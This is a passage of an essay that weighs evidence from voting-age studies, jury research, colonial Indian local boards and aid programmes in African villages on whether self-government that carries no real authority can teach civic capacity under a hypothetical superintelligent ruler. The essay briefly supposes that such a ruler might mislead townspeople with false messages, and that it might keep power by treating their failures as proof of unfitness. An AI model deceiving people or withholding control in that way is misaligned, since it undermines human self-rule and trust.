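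There is also a good argument for leaving the fear out of a simulation. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, argues that a long, protected childhood lets people explore before they have to perform. In a series of experiments, she and Emily Liquin gave children and adults a game in which they lost rewards for trying the wrong blocks. The adults soon avoided blocks that looked risky, so they often failed to discover the rule. The children tried more blocks, lost more rewards and learned more. When adults saw the kind of evidence the children had collected, they learned as well as the children did.

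A real town council has strong reasons to behave like the adults in Gopnik and Liquin's study. If the cheap embankment failed once, even if only because of a faulty gate, no councillor will propose another. On the computer model, councillors can build it again, find the fault, and try ten other plans they would not dare to suggest in public. Medical teachers value simulation partly for this reason. *Simulation*, an article about its use in medicine, mentions that it lets staff discuss errors without punishment. Gopnik and Liquin did not test whether adults explore more when mistakes have no real consequences, but it seems likely. If so, a low-stakes exercise would be a useful addition to real self-government, even if it could not replace it.

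Low stakes can also make people willing to attempt things they would otherwise avoid. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), American Democrats and Republicans chose between a three-minute conversation about immigration with someone from the other party and a period of thinking about their own death. On average, they found the conversation as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death, compared with 5.1 minutes when the other party's representative was a chatbot.

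### Where nobody can keep score

Lira Luttges and colleagues also tested whether talking to the chatbot carried over to real people, so theirs is one of the few simulation studies to come anywhere near measuring public spirit. In one experiment, 1,069 people spent five minutes chatting with a bot that either spoke for the other party or debated cats and dogs. They then chose between talking to a real member of the other party and contemplating death, and had to do whichever they chose. There was a modest difference in behaviour, with 67% of those who had talked to the political bot choosing the conversation, compared with 61% of the others.

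The bots weren't very accurate. In an experiment about the environment, they expressed more extreme views than real members of the parties they represented. But Democrats had such mistaken ideas about Republicans that the bot still brought them closer to the truth. As with the mannequins, an inaccurate simulation can still help someone who starts out even further from reality.

The change in feeling did not last, though. In another experiment, Democrats felt considerably warmer towards Republicans straight after the chat, by 0.46 standard deviations, but a week later the difference was 0.05 and could have been chance. When Lira Luttges and colleagues combined this result with an earlier experiment, a small effect of 0.12 remained. Regular conversations might do better than a single short one. But feeling warmer towards opponents is much easier than giving something up for them, which no one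 in these experiments was asked to do.

Practical judgment presents a different difficulty, because good performance is harder to define. The successful simulations in medicine and counselling depend on a teacher or program that can tell learners what good performance looks like. *FaciliTrain* (2026), a program for practising how to lead group discussions with AI characters, at first used a test with one correct technique for each situation. Participants objected that "there is no single right way to facilitate," and the designers changed the test so that people could choose several techniques. This seems sensible, but the more answers the test accepts, the harder it is for the program to tell people that they are wrong.

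The superintelligent ruler would face the same problem. It can correct people's estimates of how many houses a plan would flood, but not their views on how many flooded houses the quay is worth. If it marks those views anyway, people will learn to give the answers it prefers. If it doesn't, they will practise without feedback, like the counsellors who became less kind but more confident. People could instead criticise one another's plans, which may be better than a mark from the ruler.

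## Does a real vote or a real verdict make people learn more?

The Swedish students in mock elections knew that nothing depended on how they voted. If Mill is right that people think about public affairs only when their thinking can have some effect, they should learn more from a vote that counts, though even that vote decides very little. Researchers have tested this on young people who had just reached the voting age and have also followed American jurors for years after their trials.

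### The chance of breaking a tie

In a choice between two options, one person's vote changes the result only if everyone else splits evenly. The chance of this depends on how many other voters there are and how close the contest is. Suppose that each of them independently supports a plan with probability *p*, and that all we know about *p* is that it is equally likely to lie anywhere from 45% to 55%. With *n* other voters, where *n* is even, the chance of a tie is the average over those values of *p* of

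C(n, n/2) × p^(n/2) × (1 − p)^(n/2)

Here C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to pick which half of the voters support the plan. Four people can split two against two in six ways. If *p* is exactly 50%, each way has a one in sixteen chance, so the chance of an even split is 0.375. Averaging over the whole range lowers this slightly.

| Other voters | Chance that one more vote breaks a tie |
|---|---|
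| 4 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.001, or one in a thousand |
| 100 million | 0.0000001, or one in ten million |

A quick way to estimate the chance of a tie in a large electorate is to count the possible totals. Among 10,000 voters, the range from 45% to 55% covers about a thousand totals, all roughly equally likely, and only one is a tie, so the chance of a tie is about one in a thousand. If 5,000 people voted in the river town, each would have about one chance in 500 of deciding what happened to the quay. These figures assume that nobody knows which side is ahead. If everyone knew that *p* was 52%, the chance among 10,000 voters would be less than one in 300,000.

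In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs argued that it can be rational for voters to stay ignorant about politics, even if they would be much better off with the right party in power. Learning about parties and policies takes time, and a better-informed vote almost never changes what the voter gets.

Joseph Schumpeter, another economist, had already observed in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that the typical citizen puts less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge. Bridge players have a definite task and clear rules, and everyone at the table sees at once who made a mistake, while a citizen may never find out that their opinion about tariffs is mistaken.

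This comparison is awkward for Mill, because nothing public depends on a game of bridge. A national election can decide whether a country goes to war, but it is low-stakes for nearly every voter if we count only what their own vote is likely to change for them. A townsperson who plays the flood game in a team of five is much more likely to affect the result than she is in a general election, and she will find out sooner if she was wrong.

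But a careful vote can also benefit other people. Suppose that electing the better of two governments would be worth $100 to each of 100 million people. With one chance in ten million of deciding the election, a careful vote is worth a thousandth of a cent to the voter but $1,000 to the whole population. In a town of 10,000, the total is also about $1,000, because the chance of deciding an election falls about as fast as the number of people affected grows. Someone who cares about other people therefore has a good reason to vote carefully in an electorate of any size. But this reason motivates only people who already have some public spirit, so it cannot explain how they acquired it.

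Mill expected little from national elections. In an 1840 review of Tocqueville, he wrote that a political act performed once every few years does little to change a person's mind or character. He hoped for more from juries and local offices, where people decide with only a few others. If he was right, gaining the vote should develop people slightly at most, and serving on a jury should develop them more.

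### Born a day too late

Comparisons between countries suggest that having a real vote makes people learn more about politics, but other differences between the countries could explain the results. In Britain, where people could vote at 18, researchers found that 16- and 17-year-olds knew less about politics than people a few years older. In Austria, which had lowered its voting age to 16, other researchers found no such gap. Rosenqvist (2016) points out in *Rösträtt och ungdomars kunskap om politik* that the two countries may also differ in what their schools teach. Leininger, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) raise a similar concern in *Coming of voting age* about Scotland, where 16-year-olds could vote in the 2014 independence referendum. Scottish teenagers were more interested in politics than English teenagers, but they had also just lived through the referendum campaign.

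A better test compares people born just before and just after the cutoff for voting in an election. Where the voting age is 18, someone who turns 18 on election day can vote, but someone who turns 18 a day later has to wait for another election, often for years. The two groups should be alike on average in every other way, and some of their members sit in the same classroom.

Researchers therefore plot an outcome, such as a test score, against date of birth. The score may drift gradually with age, but if the right to vote matters, it should jump at the cutoff. Leininger and colleagues estimate the jump with the equation

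y = β₀ + τD + β₁x + β₂Dx + ε

where *y* is the outcome and *x* is the number of days by which a person is older than the voting age, which is negative for those who are too young. *D* is 1 for people who can vote and 0 for everyone else. The terms with β₁ and β₂ let the outcome drift with age at different rates on each side of the cutoff, and ε covers everything else that affects it. The jump is τ, the effect of having the vote. They fit the equation only to people born fairly near the cutoff, and give the most weight to the nearest.

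This method can detect only effects that stop at the cutoff. If a lower voting age led schools to teach more politics, students a week too young to vote would learn just as much from those lessons as classmates who were just old enough, so comparing the two groups would not show the improvement.

A more serious problem with applying the results to a superintelligent ruler is that the teenagers who just missed an election knew they would vote in a later one. Mill thought that people who expect to become full citizens already enjoy much of the benefit, so on his view both groups had much of it. Neither group resembles townspeople under a ruler that never means to give up control. A small jump at the cutoff therefore shows only that having the vote now adds little to expecting it soon, not what happens to people who will never have it.

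### More talk but no better grades

Rosenqvist compared the upper-secondary social-studies grades of 116,713 Swedish students who turned 18 within about seven weeks of one of seven votes held between 1988 and 2006. Five were parliamentary elections, and two were referendums on joining the European Union and adopting the euro. Students born just too late to vote had to wait about three years longer for their first chance. Those who could vote had grades 0.013 standard deviations lower, a difference that could easily be chance. The margin of error allows for an improvement of at most about 0.01 standard deviations.

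Social studies grades measure political knowledge only roughly. Rosenqvist estimates that at least a quarter of the grade depends on politics, so a gain in political knowledge would show up only partly in it. From 1997, some students also took the course too early for the election to affect their grade. But he found no improvement among students who finished school by 1996, whose final grades came after the vote, or in scores on a general-knowledge test for university applicants. The vote probably taught these students little, if anything, about politics.

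Grades might still not reflect what people do in the last weeks of a campaign. Leininger and colleagues surveyed more than 10,000 young Germans after three state elections, two with a voting age of 16 and one with a voting age of 18. In the week before the election, those just old enough to vote talked about politics with their families on 0.7 more days, and with their friends on about 0.5 more days, than those just too young. They were also 17 percentage points more likely to have used a voting advice application, an online questionnaire that shows people which parties share their views. They felt better informed about what the parties were offering.

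But they were no more interested in politics in general and no more convinced that citizens have a duty to vote. Their sense of being able to act did not change measurably either.

These results support a modest version of Mill's claim about thinking. The two groups were about equally interested in politics, but the teenagers who had a use for information were more likely to seek it out. Leininger and colleagues did not test whether the voters ended up knowing more. Parents may also have started some of the extra conversations because they felt they ought to talk to a child who was about to vote.

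Keefer and Vlaicu (2022) did test knowledge in *Voting Age, Information Experiments, and Political Engagement*. They surveyed 5,400 final-year students at 30 private high schools in Mexico, four to six weeks before the July 2018 general election. Nearly all the students took part because they answered in class, whereas surveys by post or email tend to lose the people who care least about politics.

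Those just old enough to vote cared more than those just too young about who won and were keener to watch the last presidential debate, but they were no more likely to have attended a rally. They also did no better on a ten-question quiz, either on how Mexican government works or on facts that might help them choose, such as which candidate wanted to raise old-age pensions. Keefer and Vlaicu point out that researchers can't easily guess which facts voters will look for. Somebody who cares about jobs and has read every candidate's promises about them could fail the question on pensions.

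The vote did not measurably increase political knowledge in Sweden or Mexico, though it gave people in Germany and Mexico some reason to pay attention. By Downs's reasoning, we should expect even less, since one vote in a Mexican presidential election is worth practically nothing to the person who casts it.

### Twelve million first-time voters

Keefer and Vlaicu also ran an experiment that helps explain why people bother to learn. They told a randomly chosen group of the students that 12 million young Mexicans would be able to vote for president for the first time, and that several analysts expected the youth vote to influence the outcome. They then asked all the students about the debate and the election result. Those who had read the message were more interested in both, by about 0.10 standard deviations, and nearly all of this difference came from students old enough to vote.

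Keefer and Vlaicu interpret this as a response to learning that one's vote is worth more. That can't be quite right if worth means the chance of breaking a tie, because one vote among 12 million is almost never decisive, however much the 12 million decide together. The students seem to have responded to the power of a group they belonged to. If so, the river town's voters may take its flood plans seriously despite having one chance in 500 each, provided that the town really does decide. This would help Mill's defenders explain how such a small share of authority could educate anyone.

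It would also help a ruler willing to mislead people. A paragraph on a screen changed the students' interest, and a false one might have worked just as well.

The effect was small, and the questions came immediately after the message, so we don't know whether it lasted. There is some evidence that the students meant what they said about watching the debate. Only 442 students answered a later email, but among them, about 80% of those who had planned to watch said they had, compared with about 20% of those who had not planned to.

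Another part of the survey comes closer to practical judgment. Some students read that violent crime was at its highest level in ten years and that Mexican universities lagged behind those of similar countries. This led them to give crime and education a higher priority for the next president, relative to problems such as corruption and pollution. But students who could vote changed their priorities less than half as much as those who could not. Keefer and Vlaicu think the voters had already worked out what mattered to them. That is plausible, and would mean the vote had prompted some useful thought. But people who have picked a side may also just be harder to persuade.

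### Norway lets 16-year-olds vote

In a trial during Norway's 2011 local elections, twenty municipalities and the Arctic settlement of Longyearbyen let 16- and 17-year-olds vote for the local council. Their votes counted the same as anyone else's, but they could not stand for election. About 58% of them voted in the trial municipalities, compared with 46% of ordinary first-time voters aged 18 to 21.

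In *Stemmerett for 16-åringer*, the official evaluation of the trial of voting at 16, Bergh (2014) used a survey of about 30,000 high-school students to see whether having the vote had made 16- and 17-year-olds more politically mature. Eighteen-year-olds could vote everywhere, so he expected them to be more mature than the younger students in most of the country, but not where the trial was held.

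The 18-year-olds were more interested in politics than the younger students both inside and outside the trial. Outside it, 41.9% of 18-year-olds and 37.3% of younger students said they were interested, compared with 44.4% and 40.9% inside it. The gap was about one point smaller inside the trial, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bergh did not measure political knowledge, but he did check how well students' opinions on different issues fitted together and how well those opinions predicted the party they chose. These are rough signs of judgment, since someone who wants lower taxes and votes for a party that would raise them has probably made a mistake. The 18-year-olds did somewhat better on most of these measures, and the trial did not help the younger students catch up.

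Leininger and colleagues later described these results as an increase in political interest among both age groups where the voting age fell. Interest was higher there, but Bergh says he cannot tell whether the trial was responsible. The government had deliberately chosen municipalities that were already trying to involve young people, and the summary in the same evaluation says the difference seems to have existed before the trial.

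If the trial set off discussions in schools that made everyone more interested, including the 18-year-olds, Bergh's method would have missed the effect, because the gap between the age groups would have stayed the same. His results count against the idea that the vote transforms the person who receives it, but they don't rule out a benefit that everyone in the school shared.

Norway repeated the experiment in 2015, again in twenty municipalities. *Reduced voting age trials*, a summary by the local government ministry (Kommunal- og distriktsdepartementet), says there is no evidence that either trial affected turnout in the long term. Rosenqvist mentions studies of birthday cutoffs elsewhere that found that using an early chance to vote made people more likely to vote in later elections. The ministry considers the increase in young councillors the clearest result of the trials. On Mill's account,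 serving on a council may have been the most educational part of the experiment, since councillors have to settle things with a few colleagues month after month, but only the few young people who won seats had that experience.

### A mock vote and a real one in Ghent

In 2018, someone in Ghent, Belgium, who had just turned 16 told researchers, "Currently I do not have the right to vote and therefore no interest," but promised to study the parties before the next election. Mill likewise argued that people without a vote take little interest in public affairs.

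Ghent, a city of about 260,000 people, had just run something close to the river town's comparison between a vote that counts and one that does not. In the local elections of October 2018, the council invited all 16- and 17-year-olds to take part in a mock vote. Each received an official letter with a code for voting on a phone or other mobile device, and they chose from the same party lists as adults. Most of the city's schools supported the project with lessons on local democracy. Everyone knew that the young people's votes would not affect who sat on the council. Residents aged 18 and over cast real votes, as Belgian law required.

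Stiers, Hooghe and Dassonneville, in *Voting at 16*, sent a questionnaire to everyone in Ghent aged 15 to 20 in the week after the election. About 22%, or 2,360 people, replied. Of the respondents invited to the mock vote, 33% said they had taken part, while 99% of the 18- and 19-year-olds said they had voted in the real election.

The survey contains two birthday cutoffs. The cutoff at 16 separates people with no vote from people with a mock vote, and the cutoff at 18 separates people with a mock vote from people with a compulsory real one. The table gives the jump at each cutoff on a scale from 0 to 1, with its 95% confidence interval.

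| Measure | Jump at 16 (no vote to mock vote) | Jump at 18 (mock vote to real vote) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to politics | 0.165 (0.041 to 0.289) | 0.139 (0.016 to 0.263) |
| Talking about politics | 0.108 (−0.008 to 0.225) | −0.064 (−0.188 to 0.059) |
| Political knowledge | 0.038 (−0.133 to 0.209) | 0.130 (−0.016 to 0.275) |
| Confidence in one's own political ability | 0.072 (−0.031 to 0.174) | 0.115 (0.025 to 0.206) |
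| Belief that the political system responds to people | −0.034 (−0.120 to 0.052) | −0.037 (−0.119 to 0.045) |
| Trust in politics | −0.026 (−0.113 to 0.061) | 0.068 (−0.029 to 0.166) |

Three of the twelve ranges lie entirely above zero. Taken alone, they would mean that the mock vote made 16-year-olds pay more attention to politics, and that the real vote had a similar effect at 18 and made people more confident in their political ability.

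But anyone who tests enough measures will find a few apparent effects by luck, so Stiers and colleagues applied the Holm correction. It starts with the most convincing result. The probability that chance alone would produce a jump at least that large must be below 5% divided by the number of tests, which is 0.83% even if we count only the six tests at one cutoff. For attention at 16 the probability was 0.9%, so that result narrowly fails, and under Holm's method the others then fail too. Stiers and colleagues conclude that they have no evidence that either vote affected political engagement overall.

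That doesn't show that neither vote did, because the ranges in the table are wide. The real vote could have raised knowledge by more than a quarter of the scale, or lowered it slightly. The questions may also have missed what voters had learned about policy, because they were about politicians, their parties and political institutions, which schools teach to everyone.

The real and mock votes could easily have had equal effects on confidence, because the ranges around the two estimates, 0.115 and 0.072, overlap so much. Even if the effects do differ, real authority might not be the reason, since turning 18 also brings legal adulthood and, in Belgium, the obligation to vote. Attention showed the clearest jump, and the jump was at least as large for the mock vote as for the real one. The jump at 16 appeared both among people who had voted and among those who had ignored the invitation, so perhaps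 being asked made them take notice.

I would put more weight on the turnout. Mill worried mainly that most people would not bother with a decision that was not theirs, and the laboratory experiments could not test this. In Ghent people could vote from their phones, after an official letter and often a lesson at school, but two-thirds of survey respondents had not voted. The true share was probably higher, since people who return questionnaires about politics tend to be more interested in it. When Norwegians of the same age had a voluntary vote that counted, 58% used it. The two countries differ in many ways, and the Norwegian trial was a novelty that municipalities worked hard to promote, so the comparison is suggestive at best. But it is what we would expect if decision authority matters first of all in getting people to take part.

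### Jurors who started voting

A juror has much more say in a decision than a voter does. In most American criminal trials the jury must be unanimous, so a single juror can prevent a verdict. Jurors must also spend hours with a few strangers arguing about what happened to someone else. If deciding real matters develops people's capacities, the effect should be visible in jurors.

Two American researchers agreed to test whether people vote more after serving on a jury. As they describe in The Jury Expert, a publication about jury trials, one of them had said that juries are good for people and, when the other asked for evidence, cited Tocqueville. Voting is not the best measure of citizenship, but the government keeps a record of who votes, so researchers don't have to rely on what former jurors say about themselves.

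Their team copied jurors' names by hand from court files in eight counties, from North Carolina to Washington State. They found 13,237 people who had sat in a jury box and matched 8,614 of them to voting records from about five years before the trial to five years after. Because jury service is compulsory, the sample included many people who did not want to serve. This avoids a common problem in studies of participation, which is that people who volunteer are already keen.

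To estimate how these people would have voted if they had not decided a case, the researchers used jurors whose trials ended before deliberation, for example because of a mistrial or a settlement. Jurors have no control over whether the parties settle, so these jurors should otherwise have been much like the rest. The table shows the results for people who had seldom voted before.

| Experience | Deliberated | Had authority to decide | Later voting, compared with jurors whose trials collapsed |
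|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal jury that reached a verdict | Yes | Yes | Up 4.3% |
| Criminal jury that could not agree | Yes | Yes | Up 6.8% |
| Alternate juror | No | No | No clear change |
| Defendant pleaded guilty during the trial | No | No | No clear change |
| Civil jury | Yes | Yes | No clear change |

Serving on a jury of any kind did not change people who had already voted regularly. For the others, the researchers compare the effect of a criminal jury to that of a compulsory one-semester civics course in high school, and say it is larger than that of serving on a student council. A defender of staged self-government could fairly reply that if a course does as much as a jury, the ruler may as well offer courses. But a typical verdict took only about four hours of deliberation, and many of the jurors had not wanted to come.

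This is better evidence for Mill and Tocqueville than anything from the voting-age studies. The effect lasted for years and carried over from serving in a courtroom to voting, which is a quite different activity. In the mock elections in Swedish schools, students practised voting itself, yet this made almost no difference to whether they later voted.

It is harder to say which part of the experience was responsible. Alternates are spare jurors who hear the whole trial in case someone falls ill, then go home when the others retire to decide. Watching a trial therefore does not seem to be enough. But alternates neither discuss the case with other jurors nor have the authority to decide it, and we cannot tell from the study which of these differences matters. To separate the two, researchers would need jurors who deliberate in earnest without any power over the verdict. The extra juries that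 Diamond and Zeisel seated at trials in Illinois did this, and it would be interesting to know whether their members voted more afterwards.

Jurors who failed to agree had the largest increase, which the researchers take as a sign that deliberation itself matters most. Those juries talked for about nine hours on average, and 79% of them asked the judge for help, compared with 28% of juries that reached a verdict. But a jury that cannot agree has still used its authority, because the court cannot convict without a verdict, and such cases often end in the defendant's favour. Jurors also help determine whether their jury agrees, and a stubborn person who holds out against eleven others may be the sort who would have become more politically active anyway. The difference between 4.3% and 6.8% may also be partly luck, because only 554 of the 13,237 jurors sat on juries that failed to agree on at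 least some of the charges or claims.

The stakes do not explain the pattern very well. If people developed because a great deal depended on them, jurors in murder trials should have changed more than jurors in minor cases, but the researchers coded how serious the charges were and found that it made no difference. The *number* of charges did matter, with each one adding about 1.3% to later voting. The researchers suggest that several charges give a jury more decisions to make, and more complicated ones. If so, a ruler that wanted to keep its arenas safe could make the town's decisions more complicated without making them dangerous. However, the number of charges had this effect whether or not the jury deliberated, so extra work in the jury room can't be the whole explanation.

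Any account has trouble explaining why civil jurors voted no more than before, since they deliberated and their verdicts took effect. Civil cases are usually about money, and perhaps only the possibility of sending someone to prison makes a lasting impression. That would mean the stakes matter after all, although it fits badly with the finding about serious charges. Another possibility is that each civil juror matters less, because many states don't require civil juries to be unanimous and the majority can outvote a juror who disagrees. In that case, the river town would have a reason to prefer small committees that have to reach agreement to a ballot of 5,000 people.

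People can also vote more often without governing any better. Mill and Tocqueville thought that juries taught people to weigh evidence and to consider interests other than their own. A rise in turnout among former jurors might be a sign of public spirit, since voting takes an hour and almost never benefits the voter. It might also mean that they felt more able to act, or had become used to doing what the county asked of them. The records show that they voted, but not whether they thought any harder about whom to vote for.

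## What happens when a ruler grants local self-government in order to teach it?

Some rulers have let people run local affairs mainly to teach them self-government, while keeping the power to step in. This is closer to what a superintelligent ruler would be doing in the river town than jury service is, because American courts use juries to settle cases and any benefit to the jurors is a by-product. The British tried it in India for decades. Aid agencies have tried it in African villages, choosing some of them by lottery so that researchers could measure the effect. The administrators of an online community tried it in the 1990s, with more complete power over their users than any viceroy had over Indians.

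### Lord Ripon's local boards

Lord Ripon, a Liberal, became Viceroy of India in 1880. In its 1882 resolution on local self-government, reprinted in *Indian Constitutional Documents*, his government admitted that the proposed boards would not at first do the work better than British district officers did. It recommended them chiefly as "an instrument of political and popular education". Ripon expected many early failures and warned that some would seem to discredit self-government itself.

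Elster thought that nobody could coherently defend an institution this way in public, but Ripon did. He also had a more ordinary reason. Officials all over India complained of overwork, and the resolution says the only reasonable remedy was to get people to manage more of their own affairs. So a board member could tell himself that somebody had to look after the roads. A superintelligent ruler could not honestly give the river town's councillors that reason, because it is never overworked.

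The resolution also explains why earlier committees had taught so little. They covered whole districts, and members who lived far from headquarters seldom attended meetings. Those who did attend often knew little about the outlying villages, so the district officer did the work and the committee formally endorsed his proposals. Ripon thought well-meaning officials had crushed many of these experiments by interfering.

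He wanted each new board to cover a small area that its members would know well. Officials could make up no more than a third of the members, and voters would choose the others wherever the provincial government thought elections practicable. The boards would control the local rates and some other income, such as ferry receipts. The government would lend them an engineer, who would work under their direction.

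The reserve power was extensive. A board needed official approval to borrow money, impose an unauthorised kind of tax, sell municipal property, or do anything that affected religion or public order. The provincial government could cancel individual decisions. If a board grossly and persistently neglected an important duty, the province could, with the central government's agreement, replace its members until the work was done. Ripon expected the list of required approvals to be long at first and to shrink as the boards gained experience. He pointed out that English law similarly allowed the government to supersede local bodies.

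In 1881 Ripon's government suggested that the chief official of each district should chair its board, but by 1882 he had changed his mind. According to the 1882 resolution, members would get little effective training under such a chairman, because they "must be led to feel that real power is placed in their hands". An official who had to preside would normally have no vote. Ripon wanted officials to exercise control "from without rather than from within", checking what the boards did without telling them what to do.

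This arrangement closely resembles that of Mill's despot who keeps his power in reserve and lets the people manage local interests. On paper, the boards had real authority over small matters that affected people's lives.

### What the boards taught

Ripon left many decisions to the provincial governments, including whether to hold elections and whom to accept as chairmen, and the officials making these decisions stood to lose power as a result. In November 1882 a member of the House of Commons asked about a newspaper report that Bombay's officials were collectively resisting the scheme. According to Hansard, Lord Hartington, the minister responsible for India, replied that he had no reason to think the report was correct.

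Historians have been more skeptical about India as a whole. Hugh Tinker, in his 1954 history of local self-government in India, Pakistan and Burma, found that provincial governments cut the scheme back and that district officers continued to chair most of the rural boards until about the end of the First World War. By his account, many boards never received the independence that was supposed to teach their members self-government.

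The Government of India reviewed its own policy in April 1915 and concluded that the results had largely justified it. It saw a growing feeling of good citizenship, particularly in the towns, but gave much of the credit to the spread of schooling. The obstacles it listed included public indifference, religious hostility, and the reluctance of many respectable men to stand for election. Municipalities were also short of money. Outside Rangoon and the great presidency towns such as Calcutta, 701 municipalities had an average income of about £4,700 a year.

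Thirty-three years after the government set out in Ripon's resolution to teach people to run their local affairs, it was still proposing to replace official chairmen gradually and urging caution in giving powers to bodies that were not ready for them. A later official text in *Indian Constitutional Documents* says that if local administration were freed from undue official guidance, a vast number of people would feel "for the first time" that they effectively controlled the matters affecting their daily lives.

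Mill predicted that people who receive a real education will claim control of their own affairs, and many Indians did. The Indian National Congress first met in 1885 and called for more elected members in the legislative councils. Jawaharlal Nehru and Vallabhbhai Patel each headed a city's municipal government in the 1920s and later became India's first prime minister and deputy prime minister.

But the boards did little to start this. Nehru and Patel were already campaigning against British rule when they took those posts. *Wit & Wisdom* describes an official digest of Indian newspapers from January 1884 that included demands for wider participation in local affairs. Provinces were still passing the laws that set up the new boards, so these demands can hardly have come from experience with them. Ripon had himself cited the rapid growth of an educated, public-spirited class as a reason for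 creating the boards.

Historians such as Anil Seal have instead suggested that boards and councils drew local notables into provincial and then national politics by giving them taxes, contracts and offices to compete for. If this is right, local self-government can increase the demand for power whether or not it teaches people to govern.

The 1915 review also reports an opposing demand from educated townspeople, who increasingly wanted more efficient health and education services, even if experts controlled them more directly. Mill did not expect educated people to ask for this, but it seems reasonable when sanitation is poor. Under a superintelligent ruler, which would be the best available expert on nearly everything, townspeople might want it more as they became more educated.

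The British found that they could delay when faced with a demand for control, although Mill had thought a ruler would have to either give way or refuse. Near the end of the First World War, a member of India's central legislative council proposed that the council choose India's representative at the Imperial War Conference. A government spokesman told him he was "beating his head against a wall". He explained that the conference was for people responsible for governing parts of the Empire. Council members did not qualify because they had been given no responsibility for governing India.

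Nehru made a related complaint in his autobiography about his time heading Allahabad's municipal board. He wrote that officials blamed the municipalities' failures on Indians' unfitness for democracy and paid little attention to the framework, which combined democracy with autocracy and had the disadvantages of both. A superintelligent ruler could make the same mistake if it gave people only part of the power they needed and then took their failures as proof that they should not have the rest.

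None of this shows how much the boards taught, because nobody knows what the same towns would have been like without them. Ripon wanted the provinces to try different election systems so that they could compare the results later. But the provinces chose their own systems and differed in many other ways.

### Villages chosen by lottery

Aid agencies have since made much fairer comparisons. In *community-driven development*, a donor gives a village money for small public works on condition that a committee representing the villagers chooses and manages them. The donor hopes the village will gain a well or a school, and also more democratic habits. It trains the committee, checks that it follows the rules, and can withhold the money if it doesn't. According to *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2023), the World Bank alone spent $85 billion on such programmes in their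 first two decades.

Their own study followed 236 villages in two districts of Sierra Leone, which had recently come out of a civil war. A lottery assigned half of them to a programme called GoBifo, which means "move forward" in Krio. From 2005 to 2009, each of these villages received about $5,000, or roughly $100 per household, and had to form a village development committee that included women and young men, who usually had little say. Programme staff visited weekly, and their visits and training added up to about six months of help per village. This was a lot of teaching relative to the grants, which made up less than a third of the $2 million that this phase of the programme cost.

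Casey, Glennerster and Edward Miguel published the first results in 2012. Besides surveying people, they gave all the villages small opportunities to act together and watched what happened. One was a set of vouchers for building materials, which a village could use only if it also put in its own money. GoBifo villages did no better at this than the others. They had more public facilities and more trade, but they made decisions in much the same way as villages outside the programme, nearly half of which had their own development committee.

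Some critics replied that four years was too short for institutions to change. The researchers went back in 2016, eleven years after the programme began. The table shows how far the GoBifo villages were ahead of the others. The last two rows are in standard deviations.

| Measure | Lead in 2009 | Lead in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of villages with a development committee | 40 percentage points | 17 percentage points |
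| Working public facilities, out of 12 kinds | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Public works and local economy, all measures | 0.298 | 0.204 |
| Institutions, such as trust, inclusion and joint action | 0.028, possibly zero | 0.066 |

The buildings lasted well, but many of the committees did not, and members of the elected ward committees had stopped making extra visits. The GoBifo villages' small lead on institutions is probably real, but the average GoBifo village would score higher than only about 53% of the others on a typical measure. Some of that lead came from greater trust in aid organisations and in people from outside the village, which is different from being able to govern.

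The Ebola outbreak that reached Sierra Leone in 2014 was a harder test. The government asked villages to pass by-laws, report suspected cases and spread information. GoBifo villages knew no more about the disease than the others. They were slightly more likely to pass by-laws, but 91% of villages outside the programme also did so. They may also have been more likely to set up a task force, although that difference could easily be due to chance. None of these results was statistically significant after Casey and colleagues adjusted for the number of outcomes they had measured.

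In 2016 the district councils offered twenty grants of $2,500 for local building projects, and villages competed for them by submitting three-page proposals. This was very close to what the GoBifo committees had practised, and 98% of villages entered. But *Skill versus Voice in Local Development* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2021) reports that the GoBifo villages did no better than those that had never taken part in GoBifo.

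### Congo and Liberia

In eastern Congo, two aid organisations ran a much larger programme, Tuungane, in about 1,250 villages chosen by lottery. Humphreys, Sanchez de la Sierra and van der Windt (2014) evaluated it in *Social and economic impacts of Tuungane*. Villagers elected committees, which spent about $3,000 on a project for their own village and then shared a grant of about $50,000 to $70,000 with neighbouring villages.

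To see whether Tuungane had changed how people governed, the researchers gave separate grants of $1,000 each to several hundred villages, some from the programme and some not, with very few rules about how to spend the money. They looked at who decided, how they decided, and whether anybody powerful had pocketed the money. This is a good test of transfer because the Tuungane villages were free to drop everything the programme had taught them. They behaved no differently from the other villages.

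Laudati, Mvukiyehe and van der Windt (2018) returned to the programme's villages about five years after this phase had ended, for *Participatory Development in Fragile and Conflict-affected Contexts*. According to Casey and colleagues' summary, some of the physical works had lasted, but the researchers found no lasting effect on public services, living standards, the inclusion of marginalised people or local institutions.

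Liberia seemed to be the exception. A lottery gave 42 of 83 northern communities a similar programme, with elected councils and money for local projects. In an early paper, *Development Assistance, Institution Building, and Social Cohesion after Civil War*, Fearon, Humphreys and Weinstein found strong evidence that the programme had brought people closer together but only weak evidence that it had made them better off, which is nearly the reverse of what happened in Sierra Leone.

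In their main test, they gave a random sample of adults in each community a small sum of real money, which each person could keep or put towards a community project, and added to whatever people put in. The communities knew about the offer beforehand, so they had time to hold meetings and urge people to be generous. People in the communities that had been through the programme gave more.

Fearon and colleagues looked more closely at this result in *How Does Development Assistance Affect Collective Action Capacity?* (2015). The programme made a clear difference in the half of the communities, chosen at random, where the sample included both men and women. It made no difference in the other half, where only women took part. Fearon and colleagues suggest that the programme had improved communities' ability to mobilise men and women together. The women-only groups may not have needed this, because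 they could use traditional arrangements that the programme had not touched. Wright, who reported on the study for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, quotes Fearon's advice to aid groups that "starting with some anthropological work is a really good idea."

### Why the trials disagree

The researchers in Liberia tested whether people would give up their own money when their neighbours pressed them to, while those in Congo tested whether people would share money from outside openly and fairly. A village might get better at collecting contributions but no better at stopping its chief from keeping a windfall.

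That can't be the whole explanation, because villagers offered building vouchers in Sierra Leone were also asked to contribute, and GoBifo made no difference there. The Liberian result may depend on the programme having happened to bridge a gap between men and women who were used to organising separately. It may also be partly due to chance, since there were only 83 communities, split in half by the lottery and in half again by who took part, and a few generous villages could noticeably change the result.

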